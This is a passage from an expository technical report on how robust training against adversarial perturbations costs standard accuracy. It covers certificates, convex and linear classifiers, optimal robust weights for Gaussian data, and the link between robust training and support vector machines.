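# The accuracy cost of robust training: linear, convex and non-linear classifiers

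## Accuracy, robustness and the model class

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Classifiers that do well on ordinary inputs often fail on inputs that someone has deliberately altered. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace this discovery to two groups who worked independently. Biggio and colleagues got support vector machines and neural networks to misclassify by searching for a harmful change to the input. Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to see could flip the output of deep image classifiers, and they named the altered inputs adversarial examples. In practice it is easy to train a classifier that withstands small random noise, as Nakkiran (2019) notes in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, but it is harder to train one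 that withstands the worst small change.

Robust training prepares a classifier for that worst change, but it usually makes the classifier less accurate on unmodified inputs. Some of this loss may be unavoidable given the data. Some may come from using a kind of classifier too simple to draw the right boundary, and some from training that misses the best classifier of that kind. We need a few definitions to separate these causes.

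### Scores and the size of a change

Most classifiers compute a score from the input and use it to choose a class. With two classes, a single score is enough. A positive score means one class, a negative score means the other, and the inputs whose score is exactly zero form the decision boundary. With more classes, each class has its own score and the classifier picks the class with the largest, so the gap between the top two scores takes the place of the single score. The simplest score is linear, w·x + b, where x is the list of numbers that describes the input, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. If x has two entries, the boundary is a straight line.

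An attacker adds a perturbation δ to x, and a norm measures the size of δ. For δ = (0.03, −0.04), the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the entries, 0.04, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, 0.07. The perturbation ball around x contains every input within a radius ε of x. For two-number inputs, the ℓ2 ball is a disc and the ℓ∞ ball is a square, and at ε = 0.04 this δ fits in the square but not in the disc. A radius is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm. Work on images often uses an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which lets every colour value shift by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

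A perturbation of size 1 can change a linear score by at most the dual norm of the weights. Let w = (3, −4). Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can change each entry by up to 1. The best perturbation is (1, −1), which matches the signs of the weights and raises the score by 3 + 4 = 7, the ℓ1 norm of w. Under the ℓ2 norm, the best perturbation is (0.6, −0.8), which points in the direction of w and raises the score by 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, the ℓ2 norm of w. El Ghaoui shows in *Hyper-Textbook* that, in general, the ℓ1 norm is dual to the ℓ∞ norm and the ℓ2 norm is dual to itself.

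### Three accuracies

Standard accuracy is the share of unchanged inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation of size at most ε. The two are equal at ε = 0, and robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows, because a larger ε includes all the perturbations allowed by a smaller one.

Robust accuracy is hard to compute because it depends on every point in the ball around each input. For networks of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, deciding exactly whether a ball is safe is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the network grows. Published figures are therefore upper or lower bounds on robust accuracy.

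Accuracy under known attacks is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Projected gradient descent, the usual baseline attack, repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, returning it to the perturbation ball whenever it leaves. If the attack succeeds, the input is not robust, but if it fails, a better attack might still succeed. A stronger attack therefore gives a lower, tighter bound, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, add that the bound depends on which attacks were available when it was measured.

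Certificates approach it from below. A certificate is a radius, computed for one particular input, within which a proof rules out any change of class. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which the certificate is at least ε. Every one of those inputs counts towards robust accuracy too, so certified accuracy cannot exceed it. It can fall well short, though. Most practical certifiers are incomplete, in the terms of Mangal and colleagues, which means that a failed proof does not imply that an adversarial example exists. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, write the whole relation as a chain:

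certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under known attacks

Suppose a network labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and still labels 650 of them correctly under the best attack, and a certifier can prove that 500 are robust. These results show only that the network's robust accuracy on the 1,000 images is between 50% and 65%. Comparing certified accuracy with accuracy under attack also checks the proofs, because a higher certified figure would reveal a mistake. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports this check with AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks, and accuracy under attack was higher than certified accuracy at each radius. Certificates from randomized smoothing, however, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, hold only with high probability.

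A certificate guarantees that a classifier's prediction will not change under perturbations up to a given size, but the prediction may still be wrong. A classifier that labels every email "spam" has an unlimited certificate for every input, yet it is useless because it cannot tell spam from legitimate email. Robust accuracy and certified accuracy therefore also require the predicted label to be correct.

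Brau and colleagues call certifiability and robustness "logically independent", so a certifiable classifier need not be robust. For example, the linear classifier with w = (3, −4) again and b = 0 gives the input (0.41, 0.29) a score of 1.23 − 1.16 = 0.07. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can lower the score by at most 7ε, so the certificate is 0.01, and it is exact. Moving each entry by 0.011 gives (0.399, 0.301), whose score is −0.007, and the class flips. If all the test inputs are this close to the line, the classifier may have a standard accuracy of 100% and certificates that take one division to compute, but a robust accuracy of zero at ε = 0.05. Conversely, a network trained on heavily altered images may be very hard to fool even though nobody has a practical way of proving it.

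### The model class and the three costs

Training searches only within a model class, such as all linear classifiers on 784 pixel values, or all networks with a given arrangement of layers. The capacity of a class is the range of decision boundaries it can express. *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this expressive capacity from effective complexity, which concerns the function that a trained model computes. Training may fail to find an excellent classifier even when the class contains one.

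Nakkiran uses this distinction to sort the possible explanations for the failures of robust training. There may be no robust classifier for the data. If there is one, finding it may take more examples or more computation than finding an accurate classifier, or every robust classifier may be too complex to belong to the model classes in use. The last explanation depends only on the classification task and the model class, so more examples or faster computers would not help.

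The same idea gives a way to divide up the lost accuracy, though this division is bookkeeping, not a theorem from the literature. For fixed data, norm and ε, it compares the standard accuracy of four classifiers: the most accurate of any kind, the most robust of any kind (the one with the highest robust accuracy), the most robust in the model class, and the one that training produced.

- Cost from the data: the standard accuracy of the most accurate classifier minus that of the most robust classifier of any kind.
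- Cost from the class: the standard accuracy of the most robust classifier of any kind minus that of the most robust one in the class.
- Cost from training: the standard accuracy of the most robust one in the class minus that of the trained classifier.

The intermediate terms cancel when one adds the three, which leaves the full gap between the most accurate classifier possible and the trained one.

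Statisticians have long divided ordinary error in a similar way. *Resilient Linear Classification* (2017) gives the usual version, in which approximation error comes from the model class and estimation error from learning. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) comes closer still by separating distributional, finite-sample and algorithmic reasons for a lack of robustness. The better-known split in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) has a different purpose. It divides one classifier's robust error into the errors it makes on unperturbed inputs and the errors that arise because correctly classified inputs lie too near the boundary, without comparing that classifier with better ones.

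A small example shows how robust training can affect accuracy. All the data lie at four points on a line, and ε = 1. Forty per cent of the inputs are at 0 with label −, 10% at 1 with label +, 35% at 10 with label +, and 15% at 20 with label −. The model class consists of single thresholds, with one label on each side. Suppose training puts the threshold at 0.5, with + to its right.

| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
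|---|---|---|
| Most accurate of any kind | 100% | 50% |
| Most robust of any kind | 90% | 90% |
| Most robust single threshold | 75% | 75% |
| Trained threshold at 0.5 | 85% | 35% |

The points at 0 and 1 have different labels and overlapping balls, so no classifier can be robust at both. The best choice is to label everything from −1 to 1 as −, which misclassifies the smaller group, so the data accounts for 10 points of the accuracy gap. A single threshold cannot label 0 and 20 as − and 10 as +, so the model class accounts for another 15 points. Training accounts for 75 − 85 = −10 points, which brings the total gap to 15 points.

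The cost from training is negative here because the trained threshold is more accurate than the most robust one, but far less robust. The cost from the class can be negative for the same reason, if the class happens to contain only accurate and fragile classifiers. Only the cost from the data cannot be negative, because it is measured against the most accurate classifier. A small or negative cost from training therefore can't be taken as a sign of good training without also checking the robust accuracy.

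Equally robust classifiers can differ in standard accuracy, so measuring the cost from the data requires a rule for choosing among them. If the 10% group moves from 1 to 1.5, a boundary at 1.2 labels every point correctly, while a boundary at 5 still gets that group wrong. Both can reach 90% robust accuracy, because the group is fragile in the first case and mislabelled in the second. The cost from the data is then 0 or 10 points, depending on which boundary is chosen. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that such ties also occur for continuous distributions, where a most robust classifier always exists but several may differ in standard accuracy. The sensible rule is to take the most accurate of the equally robust classifiers, both with and without the restriction to a class. Otherwise the cost attributed to the data could include a loss that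 a better choice avoids.

There are two practical difficulties. First, nobody knows the distribution of real photographs, so the costs due to the data and to the class have to be inferred from theory and indirect evidence rather than measured. Second, whether a cost is due to the class or to training depends on how the class is defined. Nakkiran describes robust networks that exist but that gradient descent fails to find. This failure is due to training if the class contains all networks of a given shape, but to the class if it contains only the networks that gradient descent reaches. The first definition is more useful because it keeps the class independent of the algorithm.

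Comparing headline figures can be misleading here as well. Frank cites one method with 71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and another with over 99% accuracy without an adversary. The 28-point difference does not measure any of the three costs, because it compares one model's robust accuracy with another model's standard accuracy.

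### Three meanings of "convex"

A set is convex if it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points. A function is convex if, between any two points, its value never exceeds the straight-line interpolation of its values at those points. Papers on robust classification apply "convex" to three different objects, only one of which limits the shape of the decision region.

When the training problem is convex in the weights, any local minimum is a global one. This is true of linear classifiers with the usual losses and, after a reformulation, of some non-linear networks. Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, build on a result by Pilanci and Ergen for networks with one hidden layer. For a fixed choice of which hidden units are active on each training input, the output is linear in the weights, and a single convex program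 can cover all the possible activity patterns. There are far too many patterns for an exact solution at realistic sizes, so they sample some of them. They also extend the method to adversarial training. The result is still an ordinary ReLU network and can have any decision boundary that such a network allows.

Certifiers use convex relaxations to prove that a network is robust. The set of outputs that a network can produce from a perturbation ball usually has an awkward shape, so the certifier replaces it with a larger convex set that is easier to search. If the larger set is safe, the true one is too; otherwise, the result is inconclusive. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that the error of layer-by-layer relaxations can be arbitrarily large. A loose relaxation lowers certified accuracy but doesn't change the network's decision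 boundary. Using a convex relaxation also doesn't make training convex, as Bai and colleagues point out about earlier methods that trained against such bounds.

"Convex" can also mean that the score is a convex function of the input, and this is the meaning that restricts the classifier. Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, obtain such a score by allowing only non-negative weights between hidden layers and only convex, non-decreasing activation functions. Training these networks is still a non-convex problem. If one class consists of the inputs with a score of zero or less, that class occupies a convex region, because the score at any point between two of its inputs is at most a weighted average of their scores, and so is also zero or less. The other class occupies everything outside that region. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) prove that the region is convex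 in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*. The region may not be convex if the input is transformed before the convex score is computed.

Requiring a convex region still restricts a classifier, but less than requiring a straight boundary. In the four-point example, the score |x − 10| − 5 gives + to the interval from 5 to 15 and − to the rest. It reaches the 90% that no single threshold could, so the model class no longer reduces accuracy. Much the same may hold in higher dimensions. Pfrommer and colleagues find that some input-convex network can label every cat and dog in the CIFAR-10 training set correctly, but the one they trained, without any transformation of the input, got only 73.4% of those images right.

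## The exact robust form of a linear classifier

Robust accuracy is hard to compute for most networks, but there is a formula for a linear classifier's worst perturbation. For some simple kinds of data, there is also a formula for the most robust classifier, so we can calculate how much robustness reduces standard accuracy.

### The worst perturbation

Let the label y be +1 or −1. The margin of an input is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the score has the right sign. An attacker who adds δ changes the margin to

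y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) + y(w·δ)

Only the last term depends on δ, so the attacker makes it as negative as possible. For every δ that raises the score, the ball also contains −δ, which lowers it by the same amount, so the label makes no difference to how far the margin can fall. The most that a perturbation of size ε can take off is ε times the dual norm of the weights, ‖w‖⋆. Therefore

worst margin = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖⋆

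*Consistent Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Dohmatob, 2024) gives this derivation for an arbitrary norm. For a positive example under ℓ∞ or ℓ2, the worst perturbation is the negative of the one that raises the score most. Under ℓ1, the attacker puts the whole perturbation on the entry with the largest absolute weight. Negative examples get the opposite perturbation. The worst perturbation does not depend on the input x, so it is the same for all positive examples.

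### Certificates and training

The worst margin reaches zero when ε = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖⋆. This is the distance from x to the decision boundary in the attacker's norm, and therefore the largest possible certificate. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, state the same condition for b = 0, where a successful attack exists if and only if ε‖w‖⋆ ≥ |w·x|. Certified accuracy, robust accuracy and accuracy under the best attack are therefore equal for a linear classifier, apart from inputs that land exactly on the boundary. With more than two classes, the gap between the top score and each rival score is divided by the dual norm of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, and the smallest result is the exact certificate.

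The distance can vary greatly with the norm. If a classifier gives weights of equal size to 784 pixels, the ℓ1 norm of its weights is √784 = 28 times the ℓ2 norm, so its boundary is 28 times closer in ℓ∞ distance than in ℓ2 distance.

An input's exact distance to the classifier's boundary doesn't determine whether the input stays in its original class when perturbed. Vilucchio and colleagues study this for data whose true labels also depend on a linear score, v·x. Perturbations that leave this score unchanged are orthogonal to v. Among them, a successful attack exists only if ε times the smallest dual norm of w − νv, over all numbers ν, is at least |w·x|. That smallest norm is zero when w and v are parallel, so a classifier with exactly the right direction is safe from every perturbation that preserves the true score. Its robust accuracy may still be well below 100% because some inputs lie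 near the true boundary.

The formula also simplifies training. The robust counterpart of a training problem replaces each example's loss with its worst value within the radius. If the loss decreases as the margin grows, its worst value is simply the loss at the worst margin. For the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−margin)), each term becomes

log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖⋆))

The margin is linear in w and b, and subtracting a norm from it gives a concave function. A decreasing convex loss applied to a concave function is convex, so the robust problem remains convex, as *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) points out. The same is true for the hinge loss of support vector machines. Training also needs no search for attacks, because the norm term gives the exact effect of the worst-case perturbation. Adversarial training of a network,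 by contrast, usually runs several steps of projected gradient descent for every update.

A convex problem is easy to solve, but its solution may not be the linear classifier with the highest robust accuracy. In ordinary classification, minimising the logistic loss leads to the lowest possible error rate as the data grow, provided the model class is rich enough. Dohmatob cites a result by Bao and colleagues that no convex loss has the corresponding property for robust error over linear classifiers, except when the data are suitably separable. So even with unlimited examples and a perfect optimiser, training may not find the most robust linear classifier. In this report, the resulting change in accuracy is a cost from training.

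Dohmatob proposes a way around this that gives up convexity. He rescales w to have dual norm 1, which leaves the decision boundary unchanged. The robust error is then the share of examples with a margin of ε or less. This share jumps whenever a margin crosses ε, so he replaces the jump with a smooth curve that gets steeper as the sample grows. With n examples and d features, the robust error of the resulting classifier exceeds that of the best linear classifier by an amount of order √(d log n / n), with high probability. The proof needs no Gaussian assumption, only that the margins do not concentrate at a single value. It also assumes that the optimiser finds the global minimum. Dohmatob can guarantee only a stationary point, but he reports that it was the global minimum in all his experiments.

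### The most robust weights for two Gaussian classes

The formula for the worst margin holds for any data. The best weights, however, depend on how the inputs are distributed, so a formula for them needs assumptions. The usual model has two equally common classes. Inputs with label + scatter around a mean μ and inputs with label − around −μ, and every entry has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. (This is what "identity covariance" means.)

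Take any w, with b = 0. The margin then follows a Gaussian distribution with mean w·μ and standard deviation ‖w‖₂. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the classifier is robust on an input when the margin exceeds ε‖w‖₁, so

robust accuracy = Φ((w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard Gaussian distribution that lies below t.

This is largest when each weight has the same sign as the matching entry of μ, which makes the numerator the sum of |wᵢ|(|μᵢ| − ε) over all entries. An entry of μ smaller than ε in absolute value can only reduce this sum, so its weight should be zero. For the other entries, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the best weight magnitudes are proportional to |μᵢ| − ε. The most robust w is therefore μ with every entry shrunk towards zero by ε, stopping at zero, which statisticians call soft-thresholding. The robust accuracy is Φ of the ℓ2 length of the shrunken vector.

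In practice μ is unknown, but one can estimate it by averaging yx over the training examples. Dobriban and colleagues show that soft-thresholding this average exactly solves a robust training problem with a linear loss and ‖w‖₂ constrained to be at most 1. This holds for any sample, but the claim that the solution approaches the highest robust accuracy relies on the Gaussian model. They also show that the difficulty with convex losses disappears in this model when the classes are equally common, because any strictly decreasing convex loss then leads to the most robust linear weights.

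### A worked example

Suppose μ has one entry of 2 and a hundred entries of 0.2, and ε = 0.3. The most accurate classifier uses w = μ. The large entry contributes 4 to its mean margin and the small entries contribute 100 × 0.04 = 4, for a total of 8. The margin's standard deviation is √8 ≈ 2.83, so the standard accuracy is Φ(8/2.83), or about 99.8%.

The ℓ1 norm of these weights is 2 + 20 = 22, so an attacker can lower every margin by 0.3 × 22 = 6.6. The mean margin drops to 1.4, and robust accuracy is Φ(1.4/2.83), about 69%. The small entries account for 6 of the 6.6 lost, although they contribute only 4 to the mean margin. The large entry also contributes 4 but loses only 0.6.

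Soft-thresholding reduces the large entry to 1.7 and all the small ones to zero, so the robust classifier uses only the large entry. Its standard accuracy is Φ(2) = 97.7% and its robust accuracy is Φ(1.7) = 95.5%.

The dropped features are useful on unchanged inputs. A classifier that used only the hundred small entries would have a standard accuracy of 97.7%, the same as one that used only the large entry. But the attacker can shift each small entry by more than its mean, so that on average it points to the wrong class. The classifier's robust accuracy would therefore be 16%.

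The outcome depends on how the radius compares with the size of the features:

| ℓ∞ radius | Ordinary: standard | Ordinary: robust | Robust: standard | Robust: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 98.0% | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| 0.3 | 99.8% | 69.0% | 97.7% | 95.5% |
| 1 | 99.8% | under 0.1% | 97.7% | 84.1% |

At a radius of 0.1, the small features keep some weight, and robustness hardly reduces standard accuracy. From 0.2 upwards, their weights are zero. The robust classifier's standard accuracy then stays at 97.7% for any radius below 2, because there are no more small features to drop.

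### When no other classifier does better

In this example, the loss of 2 points at ε = 0.3 comes entirely from the data, because a non-linear classifier could not avoid it either. To see this, suppose the attacker subtracts 0.3 from the large entry and 0.2 from each small entry of every positive input, and adds the same amounts to every negative input. The small entries now have mean zero in both classes, so they carry no information, and the large entry has mean 1.7 or −1.7. No classifier can tell these two distributions apart with more than Φ(1.7) = 95.5% accuracy, and the robust linear classifier already achieves that. The best classifier for the shifted data is also unique, apart from sets of probability zero, so no equally robust classifier has a higher standard accuracy.

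Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, use this kind of shift to prove a general result. If the two Gaussian classes are equally common and share a covariance matrix, which describes how the entries vary and vary together, then a linear rule is the most robust of all classifiers. This holds for every norm. Dobriban and colleagues add results for classes of unequal size:

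| Attack | Class sizes | Data | Linear rule proved best among |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any norm | Equal | Any shared covariance | All classifiers |
| ℓ2 | Any | Identity covariance | All classifiers |
| ℓ∞ | Any | Identity covariance, one non-zero entry in μ | All classifiers |
| ℓ∞ | Unequal | Identity covariance, any μ | Linear classifiers only |

The ℓ2 result and the one for a single non-zero entry require a radius smaller than the length of μ. In the last case the best weights are still the soft-thresholded mean, with a constant b that adjusts for the class sizes. But a non-linear rule might be more robust, so some of the lost accuracy could come from using only linear classifiers.

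The data distribution does not always force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. When the classes are equally common, the covariance is the identity and the attack is ℓ2, the most accurate classifier and the most robust one both use w = μ at any attack radius. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute the trade-off in the ℓ∞ case to a mismatch between the attacker's norm and the shape of the noise. Under ℓ2 attack the two match, so every feature is equally fragile relative to its usefulness.

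Unequal class sizes bring the trade-off back, even under ℓ2. Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with a mean of length 1, a radius of 0.5 and only 20% of inputs in the positive class. The most accurate rule predicts + when x·μ exceeds 0.69, while the most robust rule requires 1.39. Their formulas imply that switching to the most robust rule lowers standard accuracy from 88.8% to 86.3% and raises robust accuracy from 79.2% to 81.4%. Always predicting the larger class would give 80% at any radius, so the most accurate rule is less robust here than a constant prediction. The attack brings the classes closer together, which increases the effect of their unequal sizes and shifts the best boundary away from the larger class. A linear rule is optimal here among all classifiers, so the entire loss of accuracy again comes from the data.

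With three classes, the most robust rule may never predict one of them. Dobriban and colleagues put a third class halfway between the other two, so its natural region is a strip between two parallel boundaries. If the strip is narrower than 2ε, no point inside it is robust, and removing the strip helps the outer classes. A slight change in the class sizes can therefore make the best strip's width jump from zero to more than 2ε. They conjecture that two parallel boundaries are optimal among all classifiers in this setting, but prove it only when the middle class is rare enough.

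### Unequal noise and linear transformers

Features usually differ in how noisy they are, and then there can be a trade-off under ℓ2 attack even with classes of equal size. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives the most robust weights for a general covariance matrix Σ:

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, with τ chosen so that τ‖w‖₂ equals the radius

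Setting τ to zero gives the ordinary weights. Suppose one feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. They are equally informative, so the ordinary classifier gives the second a weight ten times as large to make up for its smaller scale, which makes the classifier easy to attack. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.122, τ is 0.09 and the weights become 0.92 and 1. Standard accuracy falls from 92.1% to 86.5%, while robust accuracy rises from 70.8% to 82.2%. By the theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues, no non-linear classifier can achieve robust accuracy above 82.2% here.

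Kumano mainly asks whether one trained model can produce such weights for many tasks. A transformer processes a sequence of items by updating each one using information from the others, and a linear transformer uses a simplified, linear form of this step. The model receives N labelled, unaltered examples of a new task, followed by a perturbed input to classify, and its parameters stay fixed throughout. Each task is a random rotation of the same pair of Gaussian classes. Kumano proves that, with enough layers, a single setting of the parameters has a robust error on every such task that exceeds the lowest possible by an amount of order 1/N, with high probability. The number of layers needed depends on the covariance, and one layer is enough when the covariance is the identity.

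That theorem shows only that suitable parameters exist. Kumano also reports that adversarial training across many tasks finds them, and that standard training does not, even with unlimited data. This difference can matter only where the ordinary and robust weights point in different directions. Adversarial training can lower standard accuracy here even with infinite data, as expected from the two-feature example. As N grows, the transformer's output becomes a linear function of the input being classified, so its extra layers compute the right weights from the examples and do not make the boundary non-linear.

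### A comparison on real images

Real images are not Gaussian, and a curved boundary may work better on non-Gaussian data. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore also derive a limit on robust accuracy that holds for any collection of labelled examples. As in the four-point example, if two inputs have different labels and their balls overlap, a classifier must fail on at least one of them. The fewest robust errors any classifier can make on the collection equals the largest number of such pairs that share no input.

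They computed this limit for 2,000 images from each of two classes in three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits, here 3 against 7), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They compared it with networks they had trained against ℓ2 attacks. At larger radii, the networks made more errors under attack than the limit required, with the widest gap on CIFAR-10. Training failed to converge beyond a radius of 3.8 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the classes were so well separated that the limit provided little information.

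Overlap between the classes cannot explain the excess robust errors on these images, so they must come from the networks or their training. But the limit applies to a finite sample, and new images could lie closer to the other class than any of the 4,000 did. The limit also counts only robust errors, so it does not show how much standard accuracy the most robust classifier would have to lose.

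## How the robust linear classifier compares with a support vector machine

The robust linear classifier keeps its weights small because large weights help the attacker. The support vector machine (SVM), a standard method since the 1990s, also keeps its weights small, but does so to classify new, unaltered inputs more accurately. On some training sets, the two methods find the same boundary. Where they differ, any loss of accuracy relative to the SVM comes from how the robust classifier is trained, because both methods choose from the same set of straight boundaries.

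### Margin, hinge loss and penalty

If one straight boundary separates the two classes in the training data, many others do too. An SVM picks the one farthest from its nearest training example. SVM papers call the distance from the boundary to that example the margin of the classifier. It equals the smallest of the individual margins y(w·x + b), divided by the ℓ2 norm of w.

When the classes overlap, no boundary classifies every example correctly, so the SVM needs a loss function. It uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)), where y(w·x + b) is the example's margin. A margin of 3 gives a loss of 0, a margin of 0.4 gives 0.6, and a margin of −2 gives 3. A misclassified example always has a loss above 1, so the total loss is never below the number of errors. Correctly classified examples also add to the total if their margin is below 1.

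The threshold of 1 means little by itself, because multiplying w and b by 10 multiplies every margin by 10 without moving the boundary. The SVM therefore minimises the sum of the hinge losses plus a penalty on the weights, λ‖w‖₂, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Most textbooks square the norm, but Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) note in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that the two versions are equivalent once λ is adjusted.

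### When the classes are separable

On separable training data, the SVM already solves a robust problem. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, take the result from earlier work by Ben-Tal and colleagues. For any attacker's norm, three problems have the same solutions, apart from the scale of w and b:

- Maximally robust classifier: stay correct on every training example up to the largest possible radius.
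- Maximum-margin classifier: among weights with ‖w‖⋆ ≤ 1, make the smallest y(w·x + b) as large as possible.
- Minimum-norm classifier: among classifiers with y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 on every example, make ‖w‖⋆ as small as possible.

Let m be the smallest margin in the training set. By the earlier distance formula, the classifier stays correct on every example as long as ε is below m/‖w‖⋆. The maximally robust classifier maximizes this ratio. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number leaves the ratio unchanged, so we can choose their scale.

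If we set ‖w‖⋆ = 1, the ratio is m, and maximising it is the maximum-margin problem. Allowing smaller norms doesn't change the solution, because scaling the weights up to norm 1 would increase m. If we set m = 1 instead, the ratio is 1/‖w‖⋆, and maximising it means minimising the norm. Allowing a larger m doesn't change the solution either, because scaling the weights down to m = 1 would reduce the norm.

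For separable data, the minimum-norm problem with the ℓ2 norm is the SVM problem. The SVM is therefore the most robust linear classifier on the training set under ℓ2 attack, and it classifies every training example correctly. New inputs may lie closer to the boundary or on the wrong side of it, so the lemma doesn't guarantee standard or robust accuracy on them.

The result depends on penalising the dual of the attacker's norm. With one positive example at (3, 1) and one negative example at (−3, −1), the ordinary SVM has w = (0.3, 0.1) and b = 0. Its ℓ2 radius is 1/√0.1 = 3.16, but its ℓ∞ radius is 1/0.4 = 2.5. For ℓ∞ attacks we should minimise the ℓ1 norm of w, subject to 3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1. Each unit of w₁ contributes three times as much to the constraint as a unit of w₂, so the solution is w = (1/3, 0). This makes the boundary vertical, with a radius of 3 in both norms.

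Some training algorithms find these solutions without any penalty or attack. Faghri and colleagues show this by combining the lemma with a theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues about the exponential loss, exp(−margin), on separable data with b = 0. In this setting, gradient descent converges to the most robust direction under ℓ2 attack. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest slope at each step, converges to the most robust one for ℓ∞. Sign gradient descent, which changes every weight by the same amount, converges to the most robust one for ℓ1.

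The two-point example shows why. If the weights start at zero, the direction of steepest descent is always (3, 1), and each algorithm turns it into a different step:

| Algorithm | Direction of w | ℓ1 radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (3, 1) | 3.33 | 3.16 | 2.5 |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sign gradient descent | (1, 1) | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |

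All three classify both examples correctly, and each has the largest radius in its own norm.

Robust training at a fixed radius can also lead to the SVM. *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation* (Salehi and Hassibi, 2020) studies gradient descent on the robust logistic loss under ℓ2 attack, again with b = 0. If the radius is the same for every example and smaller than the SVM's margin, the weights converge to the SVM's direction for almost every data set. Convergence is extremely slow, and the paper's illustration, with 30 examples and 10 features, runs for 10¹³ steps. At larger radii the robust loss cannot approach zero. Faghri and colleagues point out that minimising the average loss may then favour a classifier that misclassifies one example to gain larger margins on the others.

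### When the classes overlap

For overlapping classes, the two objectives are

SVM: λ‖w‖ + Σ max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b))

robust counterpart: Σ max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖⋆)

where Σ is a sum over the N training examples. Ginodi (2010), in *Gaussian Robust Classification*, derives the second for ℓ2 attacks. The SVM adds its penalty once, outside the hinge terms. The robust counterpart adds one inside each term, where it counts only if the example is active, meaning that its term is positive.

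Suppose there are four examples and ε‖w‖⋆ = 0.2:

| Margin | Hinge loss | Robust hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.5 |

An SVM with the same norm and λ = Nε would add 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, for a total of 2.8. The robust counterpart adds only 0.5, because the example with margin 3 adds nothing and the one with margin 1.1 adds only 0.1. If all four margins were below 1, both objectives would add 0.8. In general, the SVM objective with λ = Nε is an upper bound on the robust one.

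The minimisers are closer than the objectives suggest. Suppose w and b minimise the robust counterpart with k examples active, and divide both by 1 + ε‖w‖⋆. The boundary stays where it was, and the same k examples are active in the ordinary hinge loss. The slopes of the two objectives then match if λ = kε, so the rescaled classifier minimises the SVM objective for that λ. (An example exactly at the corner of the hinge counts towards k as a fraction.)

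Every boundary that the robust counterpart can find is therefore also an SVM boundary for some λ, provided that the SVM penalises the dual norm. Training SVMs over the whole range of λ and keeping the one with the highest robust accuracy thus gives at least as high a robust accuracy as the robust counterpart. This is not guaranteed for an ordinary ℓ2 SVM against an ℓ∞ attacker, as the two-point example showed. The argument also assumes the hinge loss and the same radius for every example.

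On separable data, k is zero if ε is smaller than the largest achievable radius. Every classifier with a radius above ε can then reach zero robust hinge loss if its weights are scaled up enough. These scaled classifiers are all equally good solutions to the robust counterpart, whereas any positive penalty in the SVM's objective favours smaller weights.

### The shared perturbation budget

Xu and colleagues prove an exact equality between the two kinds of objective, but for a different attacker. This attacker has a total budget c for the whole training set and can divide it among the examples, so the sizes of all the perturbations must add up to at most c. If no linear classifier separates the training data, then for every w and b

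worst total hinge loss = c‖w‖⋆ + Σ max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b))

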